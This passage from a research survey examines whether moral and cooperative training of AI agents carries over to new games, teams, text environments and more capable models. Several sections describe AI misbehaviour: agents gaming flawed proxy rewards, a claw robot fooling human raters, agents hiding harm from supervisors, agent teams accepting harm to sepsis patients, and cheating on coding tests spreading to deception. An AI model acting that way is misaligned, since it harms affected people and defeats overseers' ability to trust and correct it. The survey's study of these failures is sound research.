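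| Defective Coordination | Both players do best by choosing the action labelled "defect" | Defect |

A model that had learned only to cooperate would do well in Stag Hunt and Chicken, could not make a wrong choice in Bach or Stravinsky, and would fail in Defective Coordination. The utilitarian model's results fit this pattern, so its good results do not show that it had learned to weigh payoffs.

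Low deontological regret has a similar weakness, because a model that always cooperates can never break the norm. The copy trained with both rewards is a stricter test. Its own payoff favours defecting in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the norm allows it, so a model that had learned both the payoff and the norm would cooperate only after its partner had cooperated.

Swapping the action labels affected the models' choices, and the order of the labels may have too. When a prompt left out the payoffs, the models chose almost at random. This counts against the idea that training had simply taught them to prefer one label in every prompt, but it also means that the moral behaviour depended on a prompt much like those in training.

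Cooperation in a new game is also weak evidence of transfer because the model may have cooperated before it had any moral training. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that language-model agents with no special training cooperate too much in standard economic games and respond too little to incentives. They address this by fine-tuning a model on strategies calculated from explicit preferences. A fair test of moral training has to compare the trained model with the same model before training, and include games in which cooperating is the wrong choice.

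### From number games to text environments

*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests a much larger step, from games that consist only of numbers to interactive environments about unrelated subjects. Language-model agents were fine-tuned with moral rewards on the games, which contained no moral language, and then tested in the environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only when the models had trained on iterated public goods games whose complexity matched their capability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not carry over.

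In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pool, which is multiplied and split equally among all players. Suppose there are ten players and the pool triples. A player who contributes one token gets 0.3 back and loses 0.7, while the other nine gain 2.7 between them. Contributing leaves the player worse off but benefits the group, as cooperating does in the prisoner's dilemma.

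The extra players may explain why models learned something more general from this game. In a two-player game, a model can do well by copying its partner's last move. In a group of ten, there is no single partner to copy, and a player who withholds tokens to punish a free-rider also hurts everyone who contributed. A policy that considers the whole group may be easier to apply elsewhere than one that responds to a single opponent. But public goods games also involve more varied numbers and situations, which could have helped even if the number of players did not matter.

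A game's complexity plausibly needs to match the model's capability. A weak model may learn little from a game it cannot follow, and a strong one may master an easy game through a shortcut. How well the behaviour transfers would then depend on how well the game suits the model, so a designer could not simply pick the hardest game.

The 35% reduction is the largest, not the typical one. Fewer harmful actions can also mean an agent is getting less done, as happened when Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents with a moral classifier in MACHIAVELLI. To rule this out, testers need to report task progress alongside harm.

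### From labelled dilemmas to new ones

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, argue that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to show that a moral framework had generalised. They instead used 680 written dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. An and Du treated its choice under each theory as the correct answer for that theory.

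The three theories disagreed in only 171 of the dilemmas. An and Du trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 119 of these and tested it on another 50. They ran the training separately for each theory, with a reward made of two parts:

- The model gained 3 points for choosing the theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear.
- It gained 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points.

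The limit on keywords kept a model from making up for a wrong choice by using them. A wrong choice with every keyword earned 1 point, and a right choice with none earned 3. But the reward did not check whether the reasoning made sense, so a model could earn the extra points by mentioning duties without reasoning about them.

The test prompt did not mention any theory. These are the best scores from each run:

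| Training | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moral training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The utilitarian score rose by 0.757 and the deontological score by 0.450, but the deontological score peaked at step 75 of 150 and then declined. Training for virtue ethics never raised the score above its starting value. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned so far towards virtue ethics that further training was ineffective.

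A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96.4% of the time. If s is the share of the model's choices that agree with a theory, the theory's score is

e^(s/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(s/τ) over all three theories)

where τ sets how strongly the formula magnifies differences. If τ were 0.2, a model that agreed with one theory 60% of the time and with each of the others 40% would score 0.58 on the first. One that agreed 90% and 20% of the time would score 0.94. The scores establish that the model's preferences moved in the intended direction, but they exaggerate how far.

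The unseen dilemmas also had the same format as those in training. In An and Du's printed examples, the first option is always to hold back and the second is to act, as in refusing to kill the soldier or killing him. Across their evaluation data, the first option had the deontological label 74.7% of the time. A model could therefore improve its score considerably by favouring the first option, or by favouring inaction, without applying any ethical theory. Reversing the options would test whether the model favours the first one, and dilemmas in which the duty is to act, such as keeping a promise to drive someone to hospital, would test whether it favours inaction.

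A model that passed these question-and-answer tests might still not follow the same theory when it acts as an agent over many steps and nobody presents the moral choice as option A or option B.

### Lessons that mislead or lapse

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested whether playing simpler games first would prepare groups of four language models for a harder one. The final game was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Some groups first played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the record of play, and the researchers added these lessons to the players' prompts.

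| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | – |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All three earlier games, in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| All three earlier games, from simple to complex | 153.6 | −27.4% |

Groups with more preparation did worse and contributed less to the shared pool. With about 30 trials per condition, the 6% drop could easily be due to chance, but the 27.4% drop could not.

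The players learned a lesson that was correct for the prisoner's dilemmas and misapplied it to the final game. Both prisoner's dilemmas lasted only three rounds, so a selfish player did best by defecting throughout. One model later cited these lessons when it defected in the first round of the final game, although that game was longer and allowed punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism". They say that their choice of games probably caused it, and that a sequence starting with games that reward cooperation might have worked. The lessons were only in the prompt, so the result doesn't show what fine-tuning on the same sequence would do.

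Good examples in a prompt can also lose their effect when the situation changes. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran public goods games with ten players. Up to two players in each game were simple programs that always contributed everything, and the rest were language models. Without these programs, the models' contributions fell by about three percentage points per round. Including one program nearly stopped the decline, and including two produced a slight rise.

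After ten rounds, each model played a single game with nine strangers, carrying over only a summary of its beliefs. Models from groups with fixed cooperators contributed no more than the others. Contributions depended much more on which model was playing. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous, DeepSeek-V3 gave about four tokens out of ten, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. GPT-4.1 was more generous only after playing with two fixed cooperators in a group where everyone could see individual contributions. With three groups in each condition, this exception could be due to chance.

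Hu and colleagues conclude that the models had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. The models' earlier behaviour supports this, since those in groups with two fixed cooperators gave slightly less, relative to what they expected from others, than those in groups with none. But the final test both introduced strangers and used a game that would not be repeated, so a model that had learned to cooperate only in continuing relationships would also have stopped. A repeated game with strangers would separate these explanations. In any case, the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had not changed, so once the examples were removed from the prompt, they could affect the models only through the summary.

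An agent's behaviour can change with the amount of history it sees, even when the game and the partners stay the same. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports how often models cooperated when their prompts included different numbers of past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with one past round and 25% with 80. Several other models always cooperated, however many rounds they saw. In another game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated less than 1% of the time with two past rounds, 99% with three and never with five. No plausible moral principle would require that pattern. An agent trained or tested with a short history may therefore behave differently late in a long task.

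### From one agent to a team

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one Claude agent or to a team of nine agents running on the same model. One of the nine, the project manager, split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach the safety goal. That alone would bring the average to

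(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

Teams usually accepted more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator could not have predicted how a team would behave from tests of the single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on the other job.

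Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. On average across models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points, so the behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

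This is good evidence about the sepsis job, although it compares runs after the fact, and the model that read the records had access to each run's outcome. The link was much weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The agents in a team had the same training as the single agent, so the difference came from how the job was organised. A coder assigned one part had reason to leave the other parts alone, since developers train agents not to exceed their instructions. An agent may therefore care about patients when it is responsible for the whole program but overlook them when it is responsible for one file. By the definition used earlier, this is a failure of principled behaviour, because the patients' interests are the same in both cases.

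Most of the obvious remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently improve teams, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only in some cases. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. With both changes, teams did as well as single agents on the sepsis job. On the recommender, they nearly matched single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. A similar combination was the most effective remedy when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

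### One cooperative agent among many

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good conduct can spread through a group. It used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, teammates argue in turn and then vote on whether their team will cooperate. The researchers used a larger model, Kimi-K2, to generate arguments for cooperating, removed any that relied on retaliation, and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the rest.

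They tested this "seed" agent in versions of the game with unfamiliar stories, such as a trade war. Teams of five unmodified models cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one member with a seed raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five seeds cooperated 95.6% of the time. Five models fine-tuned on general reasoning problems reached only 31%, so the improvement came from the content of the training rather than from fine-tuning itself.

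The seed's arguments seem to account for much of its influence. When it could only announce its vote, cooperation fell from 62% to 38%. But this test may not isolate persuasion, because the seeds themselves may have voted differently when they could not argue their case. Three seeds can outvote two teammates, yet teams with three seeds that could not argue cooperated only half the time.

Hsing and colleagues then tested the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive and must trade in pairs. Either side can break a deal after agreeing to it. The researchers told every agent to exploit others. When all 100 agents ran on the trained model, 91.5% of their encounters ended in a completed trade and 85% of the agents avoided starvation. With the unmodified model, the figures were 21.6% and 13%. This is strong evidence of transfer to a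 more complex task, since the training had involved neither trading nor survival.

Every agent in the successful population had been trained, so the population's success is not evidence that cooperation spread. To test whether cooperation spreads, the researchers mixed trained agents with untrained ones that had neutral instructions, and counted successful trades between untrained agents.

| Share of trained agents | Success between untrained agents | The same, late in the simulation |
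|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Untrained agents treated one another no better overall until half the population had been trained. Even then the overall improvement was small, although it was large towards the end. In *Alignment Propagation*, a workshop version of the study, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents communicate. One trained agent in a team of five can address everyone at once, whereas a trader can influence only the agents it meets. By the time an untrained agent had met enough honest partners, it had often been refused many trades and become more self-interested.

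In Red-Black teams that had reached 100% cooperation with three seeds, cooperation fell only partway, to 82.5%, after unmodified models replaced the seeds. The teams could still see results from when the seeds were present. This may explain why their cooperation lasted better than that of Hu and colleagues' models, which lapsed among strangers with no shared history.

The same method can spread bad conduct. A seed agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation among Llama models from 62% to 13%. Bad conduct can also spread without persuasion. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which agents copy whichever strategies earn the most, and larger groups tend to end up selfish and worse off.

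### Which features of training predict transfer

Fine-tuning seems to carry over better than instructions or examples in a prompt. In the most direct comparison, Hsing and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B was a less effective seed when instructed to cooperate than when fine-tuned. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did about as well as the fine-tuned seed when given the same instructions, so prompting is not always worse.

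Including training cases that separate the intended principle from simpler ones also seems to help. The utilitarian version of Gemma2-2b was never trained on a game in which cooperating lowered the joint payoff, so nothing in its training discouraged it from cooperating everywhere. Adding some rounds of Defective Coordination would be an easy remedy, like moving the coin in a few levels of CoinRun, but a model might then learn a rule for each game instead of a principle that covers both.

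The evidence for the other features is weaker. *Pedagogical Games* is the source for both the advantage of public goods games over two-player games and the need to match a game's complexity to the model. The evidence for giving one agent responsibility for the whole system comes from experiments with a single family of models, and it concerns how people organise agents more than how they train them.

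These results are also hard to combine. The fine-tuned models whose sizes are known are small by current standards, and the studies use different measures of success, including moral regret, agreement with Claude's labels and completed trades. A model could improve on one of these measures without improving on another.

A more informative experiment would train three copies of one model for the same length of time, one on the prisoner's dilemma, one on public goods games, and one on a mixture of two-player games that includes Defective Coordination. Testers would then put all three in the same text environments, alone and in teams, and record both harm and progress. If the public goods copy behaved best, the number of players would probably matter. If the mixture copy did equally well, variety would be the likelier explanation, and designers could get the benefit from simpler games.

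## What changes as agents become more capable

To find out how capability affects an agent's conduct, researchers have to keep the training signal fixed and change only the agent. This is fairly easy with small simulated agents but much harder with language models, because a new model usually differs from the previous one in its training as well as its ability.

### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

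Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early test with simulated agents that controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or flew a plane in a video game. For each task they wrote a true reward, which expressed what the designers wanted, and at least one proxy reward, a flawed version of it. They trained agents only on a proxy, with neural networks that differed in size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and then scored the agents on the true reward.

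In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car so that it never merged.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 30, and the average across all 21 cars is about 28.6. Over three kilometres, every journey takes 120 seconds if the car merges. If it instead waits ten minutes, the others each save 20 seconds, but the average journey rises to about 129 seconds, so the worse outcome scores higher on the proxy, average speed.

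Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies, and with five of them the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases the fall was sudden, because the agent switched to a different strategy once its network reached a certain size. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

The other four proxies caused no such fall. One rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the ordinary game. Extra skill did no harm with this proxy because much the same flying earned both the proxy reward and the true reward.

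Training length and fineness of control mattered as well as size. When a proxy reward penalised jerky flying too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

These were small agents with flaws that the researchers had planted. What counts as a failure also depends on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Some people would prefer that policy, but it scored badly because the true reward also counted the political damage of acting before the public could see an outbreak.

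Moral rewards can have the same weakness. An agent that loses points for each harm its supervisors record can improve its score by causing less harm or by hiding the harm it causes. Hiding harm may take skill that a weak agent lacks, so the flaw might not matter until a stronger agent trains on the same reward.

### Better planning towards the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was right throughout training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans using two learned models, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Greater capability would improve the predictions, making the agent less likely to fail through incompetence. But better predictions would also help it reach outcomes that it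 wrongly scores highly.

A robot that looks after a hospital ward might learn to value quiet because patients were comfortable in the quiet wards it saw in training. While its predictions were poor, it would repeat what had worked before, bringing water and adjusting pillows. Once its predictions improved, it would find that disconnecting the call buttons made the ward even quieter. More experience of cause and effect would not correct this mistake, because the robot already predicts the result correctly and its only error is valuing that result too highly.

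When the scores are right, the same skill improves an agent's behaviour. For example, Dargasz's weighted robot found a way to rescue one person without pushing another off the bridge.

Ngo and colleagues add that capable agents may learn how people check their work. They describe an agent trained on human ratings to grasp a ball with a claw, which learned instead to place the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. An agent that understood how its raters judged the video could look for such tricks deliberately and use them only where it expected nobody to notice. Penalising detected misconduct would then partly train the agent to misbehave in ways that people miss.

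This is an argument about what could happen, supported by a few examples. It does not establish how often training produces an agent with a wrong goal. That frequency matters because better planning is harmful only when the goal is wrong.

### Whether capability or good values generalise further

Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently does not address which combinations training tends to produce. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that as agents become generally capable, their abilities will carry over to new situations much better than their good values. His reason is that an agent that reasons poorly will see its predictions fail, whatever its goals. A bridge designed with bad physics falls down, so any agent whose goals involve bridges has reason to learn better physics. Bad values do not cause failed predictions, so no comparable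 pressure pushes a capable agent towards good values.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and this produced minds that could eventually build spacecraft. Those abilities carried over to a world very unlike the one in which they evolved, but the "goal" of leaving descendants did not, as the use of contraception shows. Soares expects something similar in AI, where values that seemed sound in training would fail, perhaps abruptly, just as abilities spread to many new areas.

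Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. As evidence, Millidge points out that the part of a system that scores outcomes is often small and easy to train compared with the part that has to achieve them. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns a great deal about them by learning to predict text. Finally, an agent can treat outcomes it is unsure about as bad and avoid them, but it cannot make up for a missing skill by being cautious.

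Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "values". Millidge's evidence mostly concerns whether a system can recognise what people value, while Soares is worried about what the system will pursue. Developers can narrow the gap between recognising values and pursuing them by having a model with good judgement supply an agent's reward, as in Constitutional AI. The judgements then have to stay reliable while a capable agent searches for whatever scores highest, and the proxies Pan and colleagues studied failed under that kind of search.

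The evolutionary analogy has weaknesses too. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal, whereas a language model has already learned from millions of pages about honesty and kindness before anyone trains it to be honest or kind. Evolution also had no developers to inspect the results and change the training. The CoinRun agent kept its skill at crossing levels but ignored the coin, which is a small example of a system keeping an ability without the intended goal. But the agent had no prior knowledge of what its designers wanted, so it is a poor guide to systems that have such knowledge.

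### Learning from weaker teachers

Once a model is more capable than its supervisors, some of their feedback will be wrong, and they will be unable to judge the hardest cases at all. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the first problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model standing in for the human supervisor. The small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, making mistakes. A much larger model trained on those labels. The researchers measured how much of the difference in ability survived:

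share recovered = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

If a small model scores 60%, and a large one scores 90% after training on correct labels but 75% after training on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered roughly this share when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it on language tasks, which included ethics questions. Encouraging GPT-4 to stick to confident answers when it disagreed with the smaller model raised the share to nearly 80%. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, although this is the task closest to training on human feedback.

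Hase and colleagues addressed the second problem in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They found that models trained only on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun and colleagues trained a model to grade solutions to easier mathematics problems, then used its grades to improve another model's work on harder problems. Their result supports Millidge's claim, at least in mathematics, that judgement can carry over beyond the examples it was learned from.

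Moral supervision is harder because supervisors' mistakes may follow a pattern. If raters wrongly approve one answer in ten at random, a strong model may not learn to repeat the errors, because there is little in them to learn. If raters wrongly approve answers that flatter them, the model can predict the errors and get more reward by learning to flatter. The share recovered is also harder to measure, because researchers can check a mathematical answer but often have no agreed answer to a moral question.

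A model can also be too weak to benefit from a moral reward. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) studies agents trained on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with another language model grading the quality of their moral reasoning. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward, so an agent learns nothing from the grades if every answer gets the same one. For a model with two billion parameters, the grades had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which left almost nothing to learn from. The standard deviation was 0.04 for a model with nine billion parameters and 0.05 for one with 27 billion.

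Even with a usable signal, moral training in one game reduced the largest model's accuracy on 200 ethics questions from 78% to 66.5%. The model's answers were still readable, so the drop came from changed verdicts on cases unrelated to the game.

### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. This makes them better at mathematics and programming, and several early experiments suggested that it also makes them less cooperative.

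Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a small reasoning model, o3-mini, the same one-off games that people had played in an earlier study. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player moved first and the other saw that move before choosing. In the trust game, a player could hand over an investment, which grew, and then relied on the partner to return some of it.

| Decision | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
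| Cooperate as first mover | 30% | 97% | 1% |
| Return a partner's cooperation | 31% | 98% | 1% |
| Invest in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 0% |
| Offer an equal split in the Ultimatum Game | 51% | 96% | 2% |

Lu and colleagues describe o3-mini's choices as consistent with perfectly rational self-interest. Self-interest explains why it never rewarded a partner who had already cooperated, but does not fully explain why it never cooperated first. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation gave each player 75 points, mutual defection gave each 30, and a lone defector got 80 while the partner got 20. Half of the people in that version returned cooperation, and 4% cooperated after a defection. Against them, a first mover would average 47.5 points by cooperating and 32 by defecting. But o3-mini predicted that only about 6% of partners would return cooperation, and this underestimate would have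 lowered its score.

GPT-4o's generosity depended on the wording of its instructions rather than on principle. When Lu and colleagues gave it the original instructions for human participants, it cooperated 95% of the time after its partner had defected. When they reworded the instructions, this fell to 2%.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar divide in a repeated game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, only one of which let its members reward and punish one another. Players then decided how much to put into their group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. It cost 1 token to give another member 1 token as a reward or to take away 3 as a punishment. In the table, free-riding means contributing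 five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

All the reasoning models contributed less than all the others, and they did not benefit from it as a group. The copies of o1-mini earned about 40 tokens each per round, compared with 48 for GPT-4o. However, more reasoning did not make o3-mini steadily more selfish, which complicates the paper's conclusion. Its three reasoning-effort settings are the closest thing in the experiment to one model with different amounts of reasoning. As effort increased, average contributions rose, free-riding fell and then rose, and average earnings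 dropped from 43.7 to 37.0.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* tested whether models respond to an explicit moral reason to cooperate. Some games had neutral wording, while in others cooperating meant keeping a contract to report earnings honestly, protecting users' privacy or avoiding pollution. In the games with a moral setting, the nine models chose the moral option between 7.9% and 76.3% of the time.

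| Model | Cooperation with neutral wording | Cooperation in a moral setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model | 0.0% | 7.9% |

GPT-4o and o3-mini cooperated equally often when the game had no moral setting, so they differed in how strongly they responded to one. Every model responded to some extent. The partners were programs that either always cooperated or always defected, and the score treats cooperation as the moral choice even with a partner that always defects. A model could therefore score lower partly because it refused to let such a partner exploit it.

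### What newer models do

The evidence that reasoning makes models less cooperative looks weaker in tests of more recent models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 models from seven developers 38 games to play. The models differed little in how well they coordinated and thought strategically, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned at length.

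Two of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. These pairs are better evidence about the effect of reasoning than a comparison of o3-mini with GPT-4o, which differ in many other ways. Longer reasoning before a decision seems to have little effect on cooperation by itself, although the training that produces a reasoning model may still change its values.

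Cooperation also moved in opposite directions as OpenAI and Google released better models. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini among OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. These trends suggest that greater capability does not by itself make models more or less cooperative.

Affonso also suggests that larger models may cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation, because the larger Claude models cooperated about 30 percentage points more often than Haiku. But the larger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial in each condition, whereas Haiku also played other language models, including some that nearly always defected. These differences could account for much of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after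 a partner defected. That policy produces about 71% cooperation with partners who cooperate in three rounds out of four, but only about 40% with partners who cooperate in two rounds out of five.

Models that had behaved similarly diverged in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten, then never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Affonso reads this as a sign that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Opus may not apply end-of-game reasoning. Telling Opus explicitly that its partner could no longer retaliate would help distinguish these explanations.

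de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with older models that did not reason at length. One test was a "harmony game", in which cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. The newer models cooperated almost uniformly, while the older ones were less reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating to the end and others systematically defected in the last round. Greater ability had removed a mistake that benefited nobody, but it had not settled what models do when cooperation has a cost.

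No single game reliably measures a model's character. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as first mover in the one-off games, 20% in the neutral games with fixed partners, and 43% in the 20-round game that de Melo and colleagues used. These differences are as large as most of the differences between models.

### Whether failures become less consistent

Arguments about wrong goals predict that a capable agent will fail in a consistent way, since it will keep pursuing the same wrong thing. An agent could instead fail erratically, doing something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common by running the same model on the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts:

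error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. Suppose an agent should keep 50 of 100 coins and give the rest to its partner:

| Coins the agent keeps | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
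|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 in half the runs, 60 in the others | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 in half the runs, 70 in the others | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first agent is reliably greedy. The second is fair on average but unpredictable, and the third is both greedy and unpredictable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent with one another but about equally accurate.

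As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias (systematic error) faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

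Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the second agent's variance would fall from 100 to 10, while the first agent would remain as greedy as before. But averaging helps little once an agent has done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Critics object that their measure, error-incoherence, cannot support this conclusion because it gives the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. If bias² falls from 100 to 1 and variance from 100 to 9, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 even though total error falls from 200 to 10. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer also counts as perfectly coherent, because its error has no variance.

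Bias also doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. The small models that imitated the step-by-step program were biased because they couldn't follow it, so their improvement with size is little evidence that larger models have better aims. Variance isn't always a mistake either, since a good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random on purpose. The difference between long and short attempts could reflect the questions rather than the models, if a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one.

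After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to clarify that they had measured the composition of errors, and to describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. Their finding about longer reasoning is better supported, and it matters for long tasks whatever its cause. If an agent handles a moral problem well once but takes hundreds of steps to reach its decision, an operator has less reason to expect the same conduct next time.

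The experiments also used tasks with well-defined correct answers, where Hägele and colleagues believe the training objective was not meaningfully wrong. When the objective is wrong, however, they expect a more capable agent to be better at achieving what its training rewarded. Its random errors would shrink, but the gap between the reward and what people wanted would remain. A more capable agent trained on a flawed moral reward could therefore misbehave more consistently than a weak one.

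## How misconduct learned in one task spreads to others

A flawed reward in one task can affect a model's conduct far outside that task. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may later deceive people about unrelated matters, although nobody rewarded it for deception. Developers can therefore teach unethical conduct by accident, and that conduct generalises just as cooperation does.

### From flattery to tampering

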